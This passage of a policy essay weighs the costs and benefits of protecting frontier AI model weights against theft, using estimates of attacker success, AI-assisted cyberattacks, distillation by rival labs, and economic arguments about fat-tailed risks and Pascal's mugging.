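| 70% | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

Moving up to SL4 provides most of the benefit against a middling attacker, but moving up to SL5 matters more against a very strong one. Real layers of protection are not fully independent. If there is a 20% chance that the attacker can bypass all of them at once, for example through a trusted employee, the chance of theft with eight layers in the second row rises from 6% to 25%.

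Nevo gave a simple calculation for the risk from employees. If 50 people can read the weights, and the company is 98% sure that each of them won't leak, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With ten people the chance is 18%, so cutting the number from 50 to ten gives a d of about 0.45 on its own.

Nevo doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve even that much trust. But a risk that high would probably have produced more known leaks by now. If the company can be 99.8% sure of each person, cutting access from 50 people to ten lowers the chance of a leak from about 10% to 2%, so d is only 0.08. The measure is still worthwhile because it inconveniences so few people.

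### AI models as attackers

These estimates assume human attackers, but AI is making skilled attacks much cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 1 December, describes tests on Zero Energy, the hardest company network the institute has simulated, which has no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models beat it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April 2026.

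According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months building Zero Energy with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. RAND's upper bound for a criminal operation was $1 million, enough for almost 6,000 runs at $168 each.

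Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main conditions that favoured the attacker: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team matters most for weight theft, because much of what SL3 adds is monitoring, which could detect the terabytes a thief would need to move. Zero Energy also represents an ordinary company network, whereas a company at SL4 would isolate the systems that store its weights.

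The result is therefore a reason to think that baseline protection is weaker than it was, especially against criminals, who used to be held back more by lack of skill than by lack of motive. It is much weaker evidence that SL4 or SL5 protection has weakened. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

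That category may soon be out of date. The institute estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since exceeded that estimate. Doubling every 4.7 months would make the tasks about 34 times as long in two years, roughly the minimum time a company would need to reach SL5. A company therefore has to plan its defences against the attackers of 2028 or 2029, whose abilities nobody has tested.

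### Which side gains first

The same abilities help defenders find flaws in their own systems. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that big technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In the long run this should favour defenders, because a fix lasts for everyone who installs it and any given piece of software has a limited number of flaws, although new code keeps adding more.

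In the short run attackers probably have the advantage. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why in a blog post covered by Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack clearly works or fails, so an AI system can keep trying until it succeeds. Defenders have no such clear signal, and a bad fix can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each step, which slows defenders.

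Events in Britain this autumn fit this fairly well. In September software makers were already issuing fixes at record rates, but officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But the agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. AI had made it easier to find organisations that neglected basic security, and a leading AI company shouldn't be one of them.

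Unlike most defenders, an AI company can search its own systems for flaws with a new model before anyone else has one as good. In AISI's 2025 tests, models with freely downloadable weights lagged the frontier by six to ten months, and AISI has since found smaller gaps. In those months, a company can remove many of the flaws that an attacker's model would later find, as Anthropic did when it fixed more than 18,000. It can't do much about flaws in a supplier's chips, or about an employee recruited by a foreign government.

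In the formula, AI help for attackers strengthens the case for strong protection only if it raises the chance of theft more at baseline than under strong protection. Suppose it raises the chance at baseline from 0.5 to 0.8, but under strong protection only from 0.2 to 0.3, because isolated systems give an AI attacker little to exploit. Then d rises to 0.5, and strong protection breaks even in the worked example even if compounding is impossible. If AI instead raises the chance under strong protection to 0.7, d falls to 0.1 and the break-even probability rises to about 8%.

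### What a thief can get without the weights

Even perfect weight security doesn't stop distillation, the best documented alternative to theft. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, and developers routinely do it with their own models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

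In their joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI name the six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They list the models that each company copied from and the abilities it wanted, including step-by-step reasoning, software engineering, mathematics and acting as an agent. DeepSeek drew on 12 American models. Moonshot drew on 18, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, and used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

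The agencies say that distillation significantly shortened the companies' development times and cut their training costs, but not by how much. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no cost accounting and infer the Chinese government's awareness without direct evidence. Some details also look careless. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. The general finding is still believable, since three American companies had reported the same thing months earlier, but the advisory is not a precise record.

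Distillation saves a rival only part of the work of building a model. Even ten billion copied tokens would be only a thousandth of the ten trillion that Ord assumes for training a model of GPT-4's size, so the rival has to train a capable model itself and then use the copied answers to improve it. Distillation also passes on only the abilities that appear in those answers. Short coding problems are easy to collect by the million, but an example of a whole research project, with its false starts and changes of direction, is long and expensive. A distilled model could plausibly become a good research assistant without being able to run a research project.

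The record so far supports this. Just Security, a law and policy journal, puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at about seven months on average since 2023, despite distillation. It attributes the gap partly to chips, since the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14%. (That is close to the one-fifth share in the earlier example.) Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking the copying. Kratsios was defending a policy, but a rival that depends on new answers from its competitors' models is clearly in a weaker position than one that has the models.

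Distillation can't begin until a model is released, so stealing an unreleased model that can do AI research could put a rival months ahead of where distillation would. After a release, copying can start quickly. SecureWorld reports that MiniMax redirected its copying to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

### How substitutes change the calculation

The damage from a theft is the harm beyond what the thief could have done without stealing the model. Distillation, freely downloadable models and stolen research secrets reduce this damage because they can give the thief some of the same benefit. If they would have given the thief half of the benefit, the damage figures in the worked example fall from 20 and 1,000 to 10 and 500, and the break-even probability rises from 1.4% to 4.8%. If they would have given three quarters, the break-even probability rises to 12%.

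Cutting both damage figures by the same share is probably too harsh. A good imitation may be nearly as useful as the original for writing software, but fall just short of what a laboratory needs for its gains to compound. If substitutes cut the damage by half when the gains from theft fade, but by only a tenth when they compound, the break-even probability is 2.6%.

Measures against distillation and leaks of secrets make weight security more valuable, because they leave stealing the weights as the best way to get the same abilities.

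### Plausible values of d

The ranges below are judgements of the chance that an attacker who tries seriously for a year steals the weights of a research-automating model, first at SL3 and then at SL4 to SL5. Dean's standard of a 95% chance of holding out for two months is one rough reference point. A company that only just met it would have about a 26% chance of losing its weights within a year of constant attack.

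| Attacker | Baseline | Strong | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and insiders acting alone | 5–25% | 1–5% | 0.04–0.2 |
| Ordinary state teams | 30–70% | 10–30% | 0.2–0.4 |
| Top state operations | 70–95% | 30–90% | 0.05–0.4 |

The low end for criminals is based on the lack of any known break-in that took a frontier model's weights, and the high end on the possibility of cheap AI attackers. The figures for ordinary state teams are based on Anthropic's admission that its protections aren't aimed at capable states. Ordinary teams are also numerous, since RAND's fourth class covers institutions that can run such operations more than 100 times a year. The range for top state operations is wide because experts disagree about whether SL5 can work at all. If it can, strong protection might cut the chance of theft to about 30%, but otherwise it would hardly affect this attacker.

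The table shows the break-even probability for each d, using the worked example's cost of 10 and its damage of 20 if gains fade. The last column instead uses the lower damage that might follow if the thief is short of chips.

| d | Compounding theft does 1,000 | Compounding theft does 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 23% | Never pays |
| 0.05 | 18% | Never pays |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.5% | 6% |

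Spending this much to protect against criminals alone is hard to justify. Criminals also lack the chips to run a research programme, so the damage they do depends mostly on whom they sell to. The case for protection is strongest against ordinary state teams, because d is fairly large at both ends of the range.

A company may face all three attackers at once. Chances near the middle of each range are 15%, 50% and 80% at baseline, and 3%, 20% and 60% under strong protection. If the attempts are independent and only the first theft matters, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds falls from about 92% to 69%, so d is 0.23. The break-even probability is then 2.5%, assuming the higher damage.

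The two steps of strong protection are not equally good value. Suppose SL4 costs 4 of the 10 and lowers the top state's chance only from 80% to 75%, but does everything possible about the other two attackers. It then breaks even at a compounding probability of 1.7%. Going on to SL5 costs the other 6, and its benefit comes entirely from stopping the top state. If SL5 lowers that state's chance from 75% to 60%, it breaks even at about 3%. If it lowers the chance only to 70%, it breaks even at about 14%.

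## Whether a small chance of disaster should decide

Most of these break-even probabilities are low because a theft does much more damage if the thief's gains compound. In the worked example, someone who puts the chance of compounding at 2% expects a theft to do about 40 of damage. Half of that expected damage comes from an outcome they think is very unlikely, and it is enough to justify strong protection. Economists have argued for years, mostly about climate change, over whether an unlikely disaster like this should decide policy, and much of that argument applies to protecting model weights.

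### How a tail comes to dominate

Larger losses are usually rarer, so the average loss depends on how fast the probability falls as the loss grows. Suppose a compounding theft always does at least 100 units of damage and might do far more. The table gives the average damage for three invented tails. Nobody knows the most damage a theft could do, so the table uses three possible maximums.

| A loss ten times as large is | Worst possible loss 10,000 | Worst possible loss 1 million | Worst possible loss 100 million |
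|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | 199 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 times rarer | 561 | 1,021 | 1,482 |
| About 3 times rarer | 1,900 | 19,900 | 199,900 |

If losses get rarer quickly as they get larger, strong protection breaks even at a compounding probability of about 7.4%, whatever worst case is assumed. If they get rarer slowly, the break-even probability falls from 0.7% to 0.007% as the assumed worst case grows, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about the worst case.

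Statisticians call a tail fat when probabilities fall this slowly. Earthquake sizes have a fat tail, while human height has a thin one. If earthquakes varied the way height does, Japan's 2011 earthquake would have been like meeting a 20-foot-tall woman, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*.

The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave a reason to expect fat tails wherever data are limited. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, on which extremes are very rare, but people have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. Some chance remains that the true curve is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a curve that is nearly the same in the middle but has a fat tail. More data thins the tail, but no finite amount removes it, because extreme events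 rarely appear in the data.

Weitzman combined this with the usual assumption that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are. At a standard risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90% of its consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%. With a fat tail, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls as losses get larger, so the amount society should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption grows without limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

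Nobody would pay an unlimited amount, so Weitzman capped the loss by analogy with what people pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. Those payments imply that a life is worth very roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption, and the equivalent for a whole civilisation might be 1,000 times or more. With a cap of 1,000, a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life justifies giving up about 83% of consumption to avoid it. The figure is 33% with a cap of 100 and 98% with a cap of 10,000.

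Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called infinity "a side show" in reply to critics who found infinite losses absurd. He argued that the real problem was how heavily the answer depends on the way an analyst cuts off the tail. To show this, he fitted a fat-tailed curve and a thin-tailed curve to the same estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both put a 50% chance on at least 3°C and a 15% chance on at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4% chance of at least 10°C, while the thin-tailed curve gives less than one in a million.

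Someone who thinks the two curves are equally likely to be right should put the chance of 10°C at about 0.7%, which is half the fat-tailed figure but about 10,000 times the thin-tailed one. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of compounding. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 20%, a company that trusts them equally should use about 10%, which is well above the threshold in the worked example. A sceptic therefore has to be very sure of being right to treat the chance as negligible.

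Weitzman thought that how much a small chance of disaster should affect a decision depended on how much people already know about the danger. Astronomers know a lot about how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and natural selection has already tested countless genetic combinations, which makes a disaster from modified crops less likely. Automated AI research has no such record, only a few years of data from a handful of companies. Even without more data, there is some reason to expect limits, because chips are scarce and software can't improve forever. But these constraints limit how fast someone with a stolen research model can progress more than they limit the harm a government could do with a decisive lead.

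### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the best-known climate models, accepted that tails matter but thought the dismal theorem needed very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), an early draft of the reply, describes a planner deciding how far buildings must be from a fault line. The planner starts with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then adds rarer and rarer ones. If the right distance soon levels off, the tail matters only up to a point. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best policy. Nordhaus called this second case strong tail dominance, and the dismal theorem is an example of it.

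Strong dominance holds only if people's aversion to loss grows without limit as consumption nears zero. Nordhaus showed that, under this assumption, the world would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

The theorem also holds only if the tail is fat enough. Nordhaus checked this against economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, mostly caused by wars, revolutions and swings in commodity prices. Declines of more than half over a decade were fairly common, at about 1% of the sample, but the tail was still too thin for the theorem to hold unless people were more risk-averse than economists normally find. This evidence is useful for ordinary disasters but weaker for new ones, because the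 sample contains no case of a country gaining a permanent technological lead over all the others, and Weitzman's argument was about events missing from the record.

Nordhaus's most useful point for weight security is that a terrible outcome matters to a decision only if the decision changes its probability. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to asteroid policy, however much they added to the expected loss. Similarly, a top-priority operation by the most capable state may be the most likely route to a runaway rival, because such a state has the chips, but it is also the operation that strong protection is least likely to stop. The severity of that outcome doesn't justify spending on protection that wouldn't prevent it.

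The published version of Nordhaus's *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) used fat-tailed figures in a climate-economy model, and its results fell between the two economists' positions. The tail strongly affected the estimated harm, but how much people discount the future could also matter.

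Weight security is probably also an in-between case. The damage from a theft surely has a ceiling, so the dismal theorem doesn't strictly apply, but nobody knows the ceiling to within a factor of ten. Analysts should therefore run the calculation with several ceilings and report where the decision changes.

### Several disasters at once

Besides theft, a company that builds automated researchers has to worry about models that don't do what their developers intend, criminals who misuse them and competitors who overtake it. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that judging each safeguard separately can give the wrong answer.

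In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two disasters will each halve society's consumption at some future date. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption today and at that date. It would give up 40% to prevent either one while the other still threatens, so both measures pass a cost-benefit test. On their welfare scale, where higher is better, society scores −5 if it prevents neither disaster, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both, so it does best by preventing exactly one. After paying for the first measure, society is poorer and feels a second cut more, so it would give up only another 33% to prevent the second disaster, less than the 35% it costs.

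In a fuller model, where disasters strike at random, the benefits of preventing several disasters add up but the costs multiply. Once society decides to prevent one disaster, a second measure needs a larger benefit to be worthwhile, and the more valuable the first measure, the larger that benefit must be. In one example, the second measure costs 10% of consumption and is worth 20% by itself, but society should reject it because the first measure is so valuable. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three disasters in which the best plan is to prevent the two lesser ones and accept the risk of the largest.

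Other dangers can also strengthen the case for a measure. In the two-disaster example, preventing one disaster would be worth only 33% if the other didn't exist, because people would be better off and would mind the loss less.

These effects are small when the measures are few and cheap compared with the whole economy. The United States can therefore judge weight security mostly on its own merits. For a single company it is a large project, especially when it shortens the company's lead. As a rough analogy, suppose a company values its lead the way Martin and Pindyck assume society values consumption. It has an eight-month lead and is considering three safety projects, each of which would shorten the lead by six weeks. Any one of them would be worth giving up a quarter of the lead for if it were the only one. Under their rule, with a risk aversion of 2, the company should do two of the three.

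Passing its own test is a weak argument for a measure when several others pass too, though this doesn't mean the company should drop weight security. The problem is much smaller for measures that reduce more than one danger for the same delay. Anthropic used its six-week delay for both security and alignment, which takes less time than pausing separately for each.

### When delay has a tail of its own

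Protecting the weights can also make another disaster more likely. Weitzman warned that an analyst has to weigh the unlikely but disastrous outcomes of a remedy, such as buried carbon dioxide escaping, against those of the problem. Here, the owner could fall behind while it secures its systems, and a rival could reach compounding gains first without stealing anything.

Suppose a company doesn't know how far ahead it is and thinks any lead from zero to eight months is equally likely. If gains compound, being overtaken does 1,000 of damage, as much as a theft. Strong protection still costs 10 in money and prevents 300 of expected damage from theft. For simplicity, the two losses add together.

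| Delay from strong protection | Added chance of being overtaken | Net benefit if gains compound | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | 1% | 278 | 1.4% |
| Six weeks | 17% | 117 | 3.3% |
| Nine weeks | 26% | 31 | 11% |
| Three months | 38% | −85 | None: it never pays |

The case for strong protection holds fairly easily if the delay is six weeks, but no longer holds at about ten weeks. So anyone who argues that even a small chance of runaway gains is enough to justify strong protection is also assuming that the delay will be short.

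The harm from being overtaken depends on who overtakes. If it is another American company with similar security and safety practices, the company that slowed down loses a great deal but the public may lose little. If being overtaken did a quarter of the damage, strong protection could still be worthwhile even if the delay used up the company's whole lead, although compounding would then have to be at least 9% likely. If a government imposed the same delay on every American company, only foreign rivals could gain, and a six-week delay would let them overtake only if they were less than six weeks behind. The risk of being overtaken is therefore mainly a reason for one company not to adopt very strong protection alone, and a weaker reason against a rule for all American companies.

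Some people would deny that delay carries even a small chance of disaster. Lifland, for instance, wants companies to pause because extra time would allow negotiations. On that view, it is safer for the models' owner to move more slowly, so the delay is a benefit of strong protection.

### Tiny probabilities

An argument that lets a big enough loss make up for any probability, however small, can justify almost anything. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents this objection as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep the promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected profit is about 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

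Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal resists more sensibly. He gives the mugger a one-in-1,000 chance of returning ten times the money, but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times the money, because he doubts the mugger has that much. Here too, Pascal keeps his wallet as long as the probability falls faster than the promised amount grows. He loses it when he fixes the probability and lets the mugger name the prize.

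*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* includes a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, appealing to the minuscule chance that an everyday act changes the long-term future of humanity. This version is closer to some arguments for AI safety measures, which also rest on the enormous value of the future.

Ignoring very small probabilities also causes problems, as Beckstead and Thomas showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to swap the ticket for one that is worth ten times as many years but is only 99.9% as likely to work. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them, the chance that the ticket works is less than one in a billion trillion. Someone who ignores chances that small would have to refuse a swap at some point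 to avoid ending up with a ticket they consider worthless.

Beckstead and Thomas proved that any theory for valuing risky prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. It may be reckless, and favor giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something vast. It may be timid, and favor passing up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Francis gives everyday examples of the first two in *Summary*, a short guide to their paper. It would be reckless to borrow from a violent loan shark on the strength of a lottery ticket, and timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds that people can stop using formal decision theory when the values get this large.

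A company deciding on weight security doesn't need to solve this paradox, because its probabilities aren't tiny. The worked example's threshold of 1.4% is more than a hundred trillion times Pascal's odds, and it is close to the yearly chance of the "100-year earthquake" that Nordhaus's planner starts from, which people consider an ordinary risk. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* defends work on similar causes by comparing it to voting, where a single vote is also very unlikely to change the result.

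The chance of preventing a catastrophe is still fairly ordinary after multiplying several uncertain steps together. Suppose compounding has a 10% chance, the thief has a 30% chance of having enough chips to exploit it, the result has a 10% chance of being catastrophic, and strong protection lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points. The company's chance of preventing a catastrophe is then 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. That is roughly 450 times the chance of a very large asteroid impact over the next two centuries, using Weitzman's figure of one impact per 100 million years.

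Pascal's other mistake is more relevant, because the damage figure has no upper limit. If a supporter raises the damage from a compounding theft from 1,000 to a million, the break-even probability falls to about one in 75,000, and hardly any evidence about AI research could reverse the decision. A company can guard against this by fixing the damage figure before it estimates p and not raising it afterwards. It should also use the same scale on both sides of the decision. Anyone who counts the whole future of humanity as lost in a theft has to consider whether it would also be lost if a reckless rival won the race honestly.

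Estimates of the chance of compounding aren't tiny, but they are poorly grounded. They come from rough fits to past progress and a few measurements at one company, and informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more. Preparing for compounding is therefore less like giving in to a Pascal's mugging than like insuring an unusual building, where the insurer has no record of similar fires to count but can see that the building is made of wood.

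### Rules for people who distrust the probability

Some decision rules don't use p. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best choice in each world, and picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. In the worked example, strong protection wastes 4 if gains fade and baseline protection forgoes 290 if gains compound, so the rule favours strong protection. If strong protection instead cost 310 in the compounding world, it would be worse than baseline in both worlds. Its largest regret would be 10 and baseline's would be zero, so the rule would favour baseline.

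Another rule, for the very cautious, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Ambiguity aversion is a milder form of caution. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one whose mix is unknown, even if they have no reason to think either colour is more likely. A common rule for such people is to calculate each option's average loss at every value of p they find believable, and judge the option by the highest. The table applies these rules with p between 0.5% and 30%, and shows each rule's figure for strong protection and then baseline.

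| Rule | Strong protection costs 10 in both worlds | It costs 310 if gains compound |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss, p = 1% | Baseline (16.0 against 14.9) | Baseline (19.0 against 14.9) |
| Lowest average loss, p = 5% | Strong (23.8 against 34.5) | Baseline (38.8 against 34.5) |
| Smallest worst regret | Strong (4 against 290) | Baseline (10 against 0) |
| Least bad worst outcome | Strong (210 against 500) | Baseline (510 against 500) |
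| Ambiguity aversion, p from 0.5% to 30% | Strong (73 against 157) | Baseline (163 against 157) |

The rules mostly agree, which is reassuring, but they are less neutral than they look. With two options and two possible worlds, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as assuming a 50% chance of compounding. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% has good reason to object.

Minimax regret also depends on which scenarios someone lists. Add a third world in which gains compound and several laboratories are so close that strong protection raises the owner's chance of being overtaken by 60 percentage points. Strong protection is 310 worse than baseline in that world, which exceeds baseline's worst regret of 290. Minimax regret then favors baseline, even if the close race is very unlikely. A probability-weighted average accounts for how likely each world is. If a quarter of the compounding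 worlds are close races, strong protection breaks even when the chance that gains compound is 2.8%.

Ambiguity aversion can mislead in a similar way. If only p is uncertain, it seems to favour protection, because the believable range for p extends well above the threshold. But a company that distrusts its estimate of p should also distrust its estimate of the delay. Suppose it believes the loss from strong protection could be anywhere from 10 to 310 in the compounding world. Its highest average loss is then 163 with strong protection and 157 with baseline, so ambiguity aversion favours baseline, because it favours the option whose downside is better understood, even when that option is less secure.

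Weitzman doubted that ambiguity needed a special rule, because uncertainty about the odds already gives more weight to extreme losses and so raises the average loss. This argument works when the size of the loss is uncertain. If only the probability p is uncertain, someone who cares about average outcomes needs only the average of its believable values, and the width of their range has no effect by itself.

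### When the tail argument works

The tail argument can hold even if compounding is unlikely, but the probability must be above roughly 1%. Based on the evidence, the probability is well above that for a thief with chips comparable to the owner's. It may not be for a thief with a small, fixed stock of chips, so a company that mainly fears such a thief can't rely on the tail argument.

The protection also has to lower the chance of disaster, and SL4 is more likely to do that against ordinary state teams than SL5 is against a top-priority operation.

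There has to be a limit on how much a company gives up for security, and a rule that delays every new model may not have one. If each model waits two weeks and the delays add up, the company in the earlier example reaches its ten-week limit after five models.

Finally, a small chance of disaster should decide only if the other choice doesn't risk an equally bad outcome. This condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose strong protection lowers the chance of theft by a fairly modest 20 percentage points and causes a six-week delay. If being overtaken is as bad as theft, strong protection breaks even only when the chance of compounding is about 26%. If being overtaken is a quarter as bad, the break-even chance is about 4%.
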